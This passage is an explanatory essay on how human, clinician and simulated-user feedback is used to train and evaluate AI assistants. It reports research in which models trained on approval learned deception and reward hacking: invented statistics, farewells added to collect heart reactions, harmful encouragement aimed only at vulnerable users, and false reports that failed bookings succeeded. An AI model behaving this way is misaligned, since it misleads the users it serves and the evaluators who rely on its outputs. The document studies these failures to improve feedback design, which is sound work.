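The models hardly became more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. With the first reward model, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

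The evaluators' comments help explain why. Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which exposed its mistakes. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it backed them with selective quotations or invented statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the students had to rely on their own tests. Wrong programs often passed all of those tests but failed more thorough ones that the students didn't have.

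The evaluators kept up their effort after RLHF. They used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. They were also paid more for correct judgements. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, and those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. The damage therefore seems to come from rewarding what looks right, rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

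The experiment used small models that are now old, and strict time limits. Evaluators with an hour and a search engine would surely have done better. But many paid raters work under similar limits, and users who click a thumbs-up may spend only seconds judging a response. In programming, developers can avoid some of the problem by running each program on thorough tests.

### Training on heart reactions at Meta

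Meta has published an example of combining approval with other rewards. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press on a reply and choose a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of an assistant with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for predicted hearts, and compared them in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

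| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

These weights aren't directly comparable with those in the business-plan example, because Meta applied each reward to its own set of prompts, but the trade-off is similar. As the weight on hearts increased, the assistant received more hearts, but its helpfulness score from a separate reward model fell. Safety scores also got worse in both versions trained on hearts. The phrase "maintaining helpfulness and safety" in the paper's introduction is too favourable, given the 16% drop.

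The farewells are an example of what developers call reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model trained most heavily on hearts began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished, sometimes several times in a row.

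Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies. Many of those questions were probably empty offers of further help. But a medical assistant needs to ask about missing facts, and in Google's SymptomAI study, interviewing users improved the diagnoses. An approval signal that comes mainly from friendly chats could therefore train a health assistant to ask too few questions.

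Only about one reply in 1,000 received a heart, so the 28% rise means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Nobody knows what users thought of the other 99.9% of replies, and users may not send a heart after learning something useful but unwelcome, such as that two medicines interact badly.

Han and colleagues chose this signal because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, and because the reward model's scores closely tracked the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the assistant (a correlation of 0.95). These results do not establish that hearts are a good measure of help, since people who already like chatting to an assistant may both give more hearts and return more often.

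The paper also found that the heart model gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering out such examples barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to balance it. As a better method for future work, they suggest counting hearts only when a reply already scores well for helpfulness. In the business-plan example, a developer could require a quality score of at least 0.7, which would rule out the flattering reply, at 0.6, however much people liked it. This works only if the quality score is sound, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues is a reason to check it.

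### When only a few users reward harmful replies

Meta's averages could hide very different effects on different people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users because testing it on real ones would have been unethical. In each round, a small Llama 3 model talked to these users, received thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and was trained further on the results.

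Some simulated users asked a therapy chatbot to support a harmful wish, such as returning to drug use, and approved if it did. Others asked a booking assistant for a ticket, but its booking tool always failed, and they disapproved if it mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging the harmful wishes and the booking assistant was reporting that failed bookings had gone through. The original model, which had gone through safety training, rarely did either.

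In a more realistic version of the therapy test, only 2% of the users approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful replies, while the other 98% still received sensible advice. A developer would be unlikely to notice the problem in an A/B test. If the harmful replies increased approval among that 2% from 30% to 90%, average approval would rise by 1.2 percentage points, and the developer would see a small improvement.

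The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from inventing successful bookings. However, the assistant began to discourage people from travelling instead, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

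Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores looked the same as before training. This matters for promises like OpenAI's because a general sycophancy test would probably have caught an update that flattered almost everyone, but it could miss an assistant that flatters only people who give certain signs of wanting it. To find such cases, a developer would have to test with conversations that contain those signs.

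The experiment shows what can happen under conditions the researchers designed. They wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful replies. In the therapy test, their descriptions of users hinted at who was easily led, although the result also held when the model wasn't told that those users were gullible. Williams and colleagues say another of their scenarios is unrealistic because it has users try something harmful and then enjoy it. Real companies also use several rewards at once. But it is hard to dispute the central assumption that a small minority of users sometimes approves of replies that harm them.

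### Approval in conversations that put users' judgement at risk

In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of real users' conversations led by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could weaken people's own judgement. The assistant might confirm a false belief, make moral judgements for the user, or take over personal decisions, for example by scripting every message to a romantic partner. The researchers used Claude to classify the conversations so that staff didn't have to read them.

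Severe risks were rare. The most common of the three, the risk of distorting the user's beliefs, was present in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds were present in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software development.

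The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and this held across subjects.

When the researchers looked for signs that harm had actually occurred, they found that users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more favourable ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or accepted a judgement that didn't fit them. Some of these users had sent a message the assistant wrote, then returned to say that it didn't sound like them and that they regretted sending it. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify these cases. Even so, they are a reminder that users often give a thumbs-up before they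 know how things turned out.

These ratings can't show that risky replies caused the approval. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Someone in distress may click thumbs-up out of gratitude for any attention. The classifier also adds some uncertainty. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is fairly easy to achieve on a four-level scale.

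Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over the user's judgement, generated up to 32 replies to each, and selected the reply that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies made little difference to how often the selected reply took over the user's judgement. This reward model therefore neither encouraged the behaviour, as raw thumbs-up clicks might, nor discouraged it. A developer who wants an assistant to return such decisions to the user would have to reward that directly.

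### A leaderboard built on visitors' votes

Approval from outside the company also influences releases. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into scores. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), Willison says that billions of dollars of investment now depend partly on these scores.

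Visitors ask whatever they like, so developers can't prepare an assistant for a fixed list of questions, and the votes show what people prefer in ordinary use. But most visitors don't check facts, and Meta found in an analysis of past votes that they tend to favour answers that agree with them. When Wen and colleagues used these votes as a training reward, wrong answers also became more convincing.

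Arena introduced an adjustment called style control in 2024 to deal with one known bias, and later made it the default. It adds the difference in style to the usual formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* + *c* × *d*)))

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models, *d* is how much longer or more heavily formatted A's reply is, and *c* is the influence of that difference, which the site estimates from all the votes. Suppose the two models are equally good, but A's longer replies add 0.25 to the sum. A then wins 56% of votes. The adjustment removes the 43-point Elo lead that this would otherwise give A.

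Style control can only correct for features that someone has measured. Length and bullet points are easy to count, but those counts don't detect flattery, which can take just one plain sentence. The adjustment may also lower the score of a model whose replies are longer because they contain a warning people need.

### Llama 4 and the "Leaderboard Illusion"

In April 2025, the same month as the GPT-4o update, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a score that put one of them, Maverick, second on the leaderboard. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version the public could download. Surge AI describes how the tuned version, when asked the time, replied with bold text, emojis and a list of options but no answer. The public version ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

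Surge AI also says it disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it checked, about the rate expected if the votes were random. The company sells professional ratings, so it has an interest in making free ones look bad.

Within weeks, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made a broader criticism. Using data on two million votes and 243 models, it found that the site let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4.

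Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. If the random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten equally good versions will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points.

The researchers tried this on the real site by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. That 38-point gap means that visitors would prefer the higher-scoring version only about 55% of the time, but nine other models ranked between the two.

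Arena replied that the difference between the identical model's two scores was noise, within the margin of error. That's true, but a company that picks the higher score still benefits from the noise. Arena argues more convincingly that the benefit fades as new visitors vote on the published model. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero. It also points out that the researchers' simulated gains depend on how much variation they assumed. The paper puts these gains at about 100 points with ten versions in one place and about 50 points with 20 in another.

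Real differences in how much visitors like each version remain after new votes remove the luck. Arena regards that as a benefit, because private testing helps companies find their best model. This is reasonable if "best" means the one visitors prefer. But a company that tests 27 versions and keeps the favourite is selecting for approval, just as it would be in training. If the favourite is also the most flattering, collecting new votes won't correct that.

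The two sides also disagree about who gets the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received less than a third. They trained a small model on different mixtures of data and found that raising Arena's share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. Arena objects that the related test has only 500 prompts and uses an AI grader, so it doesn't show what would happen with real visitors. The researchers say the test's results closely match Arena's rankings. Even if the gain on the real site were much smaller, the small gains on other tasks suggest that the model learned what Arena's visitors like without becoming better in general.

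Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Arena was defending its main product. It denied favouring large companies, saying that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed.

Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly and to label a score as provisional if the developer tested more than ten versions at once. The label stays until 2,000 new votes have come in after release, which corrects fairly well for scores that were high by luck. But the researchers had also asked Arena to limit developers to about three private versions at a time and to publish every score permanently. Arena promised neither, and said that it publishes results only for models that the public can use. Readers who see a high score therefore can't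 tell how many less popular versions the developer discarded.

Arena grew from a university project into a company that investors valued at $1.7 billion in January 2026. It sells evaluations to AI developers, including some whose models it ranks. This gives it a commercial reason to keep those developers happy, but also a strong reason to keep its rankings credible, because its scores would be hard to sell if customers didn't trust them.

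## Which kinds of feedback make an assistant or its interface better?

Companies that used approval as a reward had good reason to trust human judgements, because a few years earlier these had helped turn software that only continued a text into assistants that did what people asked. The successes and failures of human feedback differ mostly in what developers asked people and what those people knew when they answered.

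### InstructGPT

GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model in the early 2020s, often made things up or ignored instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn it into a more obedient version called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test to find people who were good at spotting harmful text and sensitive to the preferences of different groups. The training had three steps:

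1. Contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. For about 33,000 requests, contractors ranked between four and nine replies. Ranking four replies yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so this is much faster than showing people one pair at a time.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used it to train the assistant on about 31,000 requests from customers.

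Contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given worked examples. They even preferred replies from an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

The assistant also became more truthful, though it's less clear by how much. In tasks such as summarising, where a reply should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. The two were also compared on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods. The paper's introduction reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, while its results section calls the improvement small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on these questions than a GPT-3 model of the same size.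 The summarising result is easier to trust, because a rater can compare a summary with the text.

Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted their choices with 72% accuracy, so it probably did about as well as another contractor would have. The researchers couldn't use it to learn what the customers wanted, since the contractors had to guess that from the requests.

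At first, the researchers also asked whether each reply was "potentially harmful". Contractors had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text, so the researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether a reply contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

### Sparrow and the case for narrow questions

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind assistant that answered factual questions and showed the web sources it used. The researchers gave it 23 short rules, including bans on threats and on financial advice. In one task, raters picked the best of several replies. In another, each rater got a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then marked whether it had. The researchers trained separate reward models on the two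 kinds of judgement and used both to train Sparrow. Raters preferred the newly trained Sparrow to earlier versions, and when they tried to make it break a rule, it did so only 8% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether the narrow questions helped. They collected 1,078 conversations, half from people trying to make the assistant break a specific rule and half from people trying to get anything harmful. Other raters then judged every conversation both against the specific rules and for harm in general. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any of the rules and 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general.

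The narrow answers also produced a more accurate classifier. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, a classifier trained rule by rule identified the one that broke the rule 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier trained only on whether any rule had been broken. With half as much training data, the rule-by-rule classifier was still more accurate than the general one, at 81%.

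Asking raters about one specific fault can tell a developer more than asking which reply they prefer, and can require fewer answers. Suppose raters compare two replies about a painkiller, one of which recommends too high a dose. Because they also weigh tone, length and layout, they choose the safer reply only 60% of the time. A developer would need nearly 200 such choices for a good chance of distinguishing this from random choice, and still wouldn't know what the raters had objected to. Now suppose raters have the packet and only have to say whether the dose is above the printed limit. If they are right 90% of the time, about a dozen answers would be enough. The developer would also know which fault to fix, and could decide how much it should count against a pleasant tone.

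However, a narrow question, like a rubric, only catches faults its author thought of. When people tried to get any kind of harmful response from Sparrow, at least 19 of the 566 conversations revealed a harm that none of its rules covered. A general question is therefore still useful for discovering faults, which the developer can then write new rules to prevent.

Raters who read one conversation at a time can't notice faults that appear only across many conversations. An assistant could obey Sparrow's rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still hardly ever mention women when people ask about notable scientists. Sparrow had a fault of this kind. After training, it relied slightly more on stereotypes when a question didn't contain enough information to answer, largely because it had become less likely to say that it didn't know.

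### Clinicians and conversations about mental health

Raters without clinical training would struggle to judge a reply to someone who may be psychotic or suicidal. OpenAI enlisted more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners to help update GPT-5, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Some wrote ideal replies, some rated or analysed the model's replies, and others gave general advice. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in such conversations and used them to train the model.

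Psychiatrists and psychologists then judged more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. OpenAI ran automated tests as well, which scored how often the model complied with its guides:

| Subject | Clinicians: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o | Automated test: August GPT-5 | Automated test: updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
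| Emotional reliance on the assistant | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are good evidence of improvement, though a smaller improvement than the automated scores suggest. On the automated test for emotional reliance, the share of failing replies fell from 50% to 3%, a reduction of 94%. The gap between the clinicians' ratings and the automated scores proves little, because the two comparisons start from different models. Still, a model trained on a guide is bound to score well when it is tested against the same guide.

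OpenAI reports the clinicians' results only as relative reductions. A 42% reduction could mean a fall from 50% of replies to 29%, or from 10% to about 6%, and someone deciding whether the assistant is safe enough would want to know which.

Clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, would be about 0.42 to 0.54 if half of the replies were undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if a fifth were. The clinicians disagreed about what a good reply looks like, as other studies of mental-health raters have also found.

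The company was also measuring its own product, with its own definitions and test conversations. Members of the clinician network that rated the replies had also written ideal replies, so the ratings may partly reflect how well the model has picked up the network's style. A stronger check would have outside clinicians write their own test conversations and rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a rise in high-risk conversations that continued through GPT-5.1, which came out after this update. Their finding is a partial outside check, but it concerns health advice in general.

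Ordinary approval would have been a poor guide here. OpenAI estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. An A/B test that averages over all users would barely show effects on these groups. In a follow-up on recognising risks that build up over time, OpenAI reports that users had no meaningful preference in everyday chats between replies with and without its new "safety summaries", so a team looking for a rise in approval would have found no reason to keep the feature.

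### Critiques and evidence for raters

Raters can also get help from another model. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into this code and describe each one. Contractors then compared critiques of the altered code, using the descriptions to check which critiques had found the bug. The contractors agreed with each other more often than when they had no known bug to look for, and critics trained without the inserted bugs were much worse.

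CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. But it reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints. When contractors started from its critique and could delete or edit the comments, their reviews were more complete than those of contractors working alone and had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's.

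The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the reply deserved a much lower rating. Second raters who saw no critique lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from CriticGPT selecting weaker replies for review, and some from critiques persuading contractors that good replies were faulty.

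McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether feedback from assisted raters produces a better assistant, because training one assistant with that feedback and another without it would have cost too much. They acknowledge that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own, for example by always objecting to a harmless style of programming.

Later work at Google DeepMind examined the parts of an AI's help separately. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to check single sentences from Gemini's replies. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It checked each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that reached the same verdict.

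Overall, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers then gave different groups different parts of its output to see what would help people most with these hard sentences.

Only search results with quotations clearly helped people judge sentences correctly. People in this group didn't see the AI fact-checker's verdict. When that verdict was right, they judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored about 85% when the verdict was right, but significantly worse than people without help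 when it was wrong. Overall, they were not detectably more accurate than people without help.

Using the AI's verdict when its confidence was high, and otherwise a majority vote of people shown the quotations, gave 91.3% accuracy, better than the AI or people alone. In a later round, people from the same pool were more accurate on their own than before, at 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Showing them the full output, with a verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate. A developer would have to keep testing whether the AI's help still improves people's accuracy.

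Showing raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts had no detectable effect, perhaps because the raters ignored both. Longer exchanges may work slightly better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), groups of one person and two AI judges followed a debate and then discussed it. Among the people who were mostly wrong at the start, accuracy rose from 33% to 40% after the debate and 42% after the discussion.

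Paying people for accuracy may not reduce over-reliance either. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions data that an AI had already filled in. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference to accuracy. People with less favourable attitudes to AI missed fewer of its mistakes, although more than half of participants had skipped the attitude survey.

### Asking again when the result is known

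A critique helps raters notice more in a reply, but they may still have to guess what will happen when somebody acts on the reply. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this makes immediate ratings risky, because an assistant can raise them by making people too optimistic about the outcome.

Their main example is a shopping chatbot. It can see the features of three products, while the customer has to ask. The researchers score the customer's decision as follows:

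- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying something that lacks a required feature scores −1.
- Buying something suitable scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing and scores 0. If it falsely claims that the cheapest one has 8K, the customer may be 90% sure of getting the ideal product. They then expect a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so they will rate the lie above the truth if asked immediately. Their actual score is −1, which they discover only after opening the box.

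Liang and colleagues therefore showed the judge what happened after the purchase before asking for a preference. They used a language model to simulate the outcome because real purchases would be slow and could cost people money. Even if the simulation is imperfect, the chatbot can't earn a better rating by making rosier claims, as long as the simulation doesn't take those claims as input.

They trained one chatbot on immediate feedback and another on feedback after the outcome, then tested both on 200 people:

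| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to return the item | 64% | 23% |

Asking only the first question would have revealed no difference between a chatbot that helped people and one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. The gap in people's decisions was large and also appeared in simulated tests with restaurants and university courses.

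However, the products were imaginary, and people chose from a few set questions with prepared replies. The feedback used in training came from a language model playing the customer. Shopping is also an easy case, because there is a clear answer to whether a television has 8K. But someone who takes two medicines that interact may feel fine for weeks, so a rating after one week could reward dangerous advice that happened to do no harm. Simulating many possible outcomes could reduce the role of luck, but only if the simulation includes the rare bad ones.

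Companies could also ask real users again later. This would have identified the people in Anthropic's data who regretted sending a message Claude had written. But many people won't answer, and follow-up answers gave information about very few appointments in Google's trial of visit preparation.

### Expressing doubt so that people act on it

Feedback on an interface is most useful when it includes how people behave. For example, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty, and that people relied too much on wrong answers as a result.

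The obvious remedy is to have the assistant express doubt in words. Sunnie Kim, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). In their experiment, 404 people, some helped by a fictional AI search engine, answered medical questions. When the AI's answers began with first-person doubt, as in the title, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

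This is a better result than a rise in reported caution, because people's answers improved. But an assistant that hedged every reply would presumably lose this benefit, since people couldn't tell which answers to doubt, so the wording has to match the real chance of error.

Showing users an AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for small pieces of text, for relations within the answer, and for the answer as a whole. When it was shown for small pieces of text, people agreed with the AI more but got no better at detecting its errors. When it was shown for relations within the answer, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, possibly because they felt the AI had already done the checking. Showing uncertainty for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers, which is useful only if they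 were overconfident.

Jain and colleagues found a similar problem with confidence scores. Their fact-checker's scores were fairly accurate and never exceeded 62% on the hard sentences. Yet when the verdict was wrong, people who saw it with its score did significantly worse than people without help. For people who saw the verdict alone, the drop was not significant. Perhaps the score's precision made the verdict look better founded, even though a low score should have made people more careful.

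### Warnings and permission requests

Warnings may not solve this. Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the evidence could be misleading and the verdict wrong, but many still relied too much on the AI's help. Everyone with AI help got these warnings, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done even worse without them.

Older research on web browsers suggests that a warning works better if it interrupts people. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong sent 60 people fake messages that led to fraudulent websites. When the browser blocked the page and made people choose what to do, 79% heeded the warning. When it showed a warning without blocking the page, only one person did. A line of small print under a chatbot's reply is more like the second kind of warning.

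Permission requests interrupt people, but they can become routine. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied phone users in *Android Permissions* (2012), when Android showed users a list of what an app could access before they installed it. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list. In a survey of 308 users, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

These studies predate AI assistants, but an assistant that asks before it sends an email or deletes a file depends on the same habits. Counting approvals won't show whether people read the requests. If one request in 50 is harmful, somebody who approves everything makes the right choice 98% of the time. A tester could instead plant a few harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many people refuse them. The tester should also count refusals of harmless requests, since a person who refuses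 everything isn't reading the requests either.

### Comparing the cases

The cases differ in whether anyone could check the result, how specific the question was, what the judge knew, and when they gave their judgement:

| Feedback | Could anyone check the result? | Question | What the judge knew | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Sometimes, as with summaries | Which replies are best? | The request and the replies | At once |
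| Sparrow's rules | Mostly, against the rule | Did it break this rule? | The rule and the conversation | At once |
| OpenAI's clinicians | Not from the reply alone | Is this reply desirable? | Clinical training | At once |
| CriticGPT | Yes, for planted bugs | What is wrong with this code? | Programming, plus the critique | After a long review |
| Google DeepMind's fact-checking | Yes | Is this sentence accurate? | Search results and quotations | After checking |
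| Shopping chatbot | Yes | Which service was better? | Whether the product was suitable | After the outcome |
| Thumbs-up clicks in the GPT-4o update | Rarely | Do you like this? | Whatever the user happened to know | Usually at once |

The rows can't show which feature matters most, because the projects also differed in their models and tasks. Comparisons within single studies are better evidence. Glaese and colleagues asked about the same conversations in two ways, and the specific question gave more consistent answers. Jain and colleagues kept the question the same and changed what people could see. Liang and colleagues collected judgements after the outcome instead of before it, and people made much better decisions with the resulting chatbot.

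Feedback that is weak in one respect can make up for it in another. The shopping judge answered a broad question, but had already seen whether the product was suitable. Sparrow's raters judged immediately, but most of its rules required no knowledge of later events. OpenAI's clinicians had neither a known outcome nor a simple rule to apply, so they had to rely mostly on their training, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the replies.

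When a patient asks an assistant about two medicines, the developer could have a pharmacist check the reply against a drug reference to see whether it names the interaction. This check takes minutes, but it doesn't show whether the patient understood the reply. To find that out, the developer could ask the patient a few days later which tablets they took.

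## Can simulated users and AI graders replace people?

Tests with people, such as asking patients a few days later which tablets they took, are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models instead. A simulated user is a model that plays the person talking to the assistant, and an AI grader is a model that scores the assistant's replies. One model can do both jobs, for instance by playing a customer and then filling in the satisfaction survey, but a model that is good at one may be bad at the other.

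To set up a simulated user, a developer gives a model a goal, some background and perhaps a personality, and tells it to write one message at a time. These instructions need to include facts the assistant doesn't have, such as which medicines the person takes, or the assistant would have nothing to find out. An AI grader gets a finished conversation and usually a rubric, and returns a score, a category or a choice between two replies.

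Simulated users cost much less than people. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid $5.33 for the average maths-tutoring conversation with a person and $6.50 for a writing session, compared with about ten cents for a simulated one. A team can also run the same simulated users on every new version of the assistant, and use them to test conversations that might harm real people, which is why Williams and colleagues simulated vulnerable users.

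### Simulated customers are too easy

Two studies from 2026 compared people with simulated users on τ-bench, a test in which an assistant serves customers of a shop or an airline. The assistant looks up and changes orders or bookings in a database, and succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated users, all using the same assistant. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% at best. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used 18 of the shop tasks, an older assistant, and participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

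| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages (Zhou and colleagues; GPT-4o as customer) | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite messages (Zhou and colleagues; GPT-4o as customer) | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Messages with a question (Seshadri and colleagues) | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| Failures that the assistant caused (Seshadri and colleagues) | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Failures that the user caused (Seshadri and colleagues) | 62.2% | 40.0% |

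A simulated customer tends to open with a name, an email address and an order number, while a real one may just say that they need help with a return. Real customers also lose their temper more. Simulated customers therefore give the assistant less practice at the hard parts of customer service, such as working out what an impatient person wants.

For the last two rows, the researchers themselves classified 45 failed conversations of each kind. A developer who read only the simulated failures would mostly see the assistant making mistakes, and could miss how often people misunderstand the task or leave out part of a request. An assistant that checked the details before acting might prevent some of these failures too.

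Simulated users and people can have similar average success rates but differ widely at particular difficulty levels. Seshadri and colleagues chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks that simulated users never completed to tasks they always completed, so the simulated average was 50% by design. US participants averaged 45.2%, but they succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks that simulated users never completed and 39.0% of the time on those that simulated users completed 60% of the time.

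Part of the first gap is probably luck. The researchers ran each task five times to measure its difficulty, and a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Luck doesn't explain the second gap so easily. Simulated users averaged about 68% across all the shop tasks, so the tasks at 60% should, if anything, have scored slightly higher on a second try.

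The results also depended on which model played the customer. With the same assistant, success on the full set of shop tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed the simulated user between two tests could mistake this nine-point rise for an improvement in the assistant.

Simulated users represented some people worse than others. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between its success with simulated users and with real people was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A test with one standard simulated customer would not have shown that the assistant served the second group worse.

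The people in both studies were also role-playing from written instructions about what to ask for. Real customers, with their own money at stake, might differ even more from simulated ones.

### Can better instructions make simulated users realistic?

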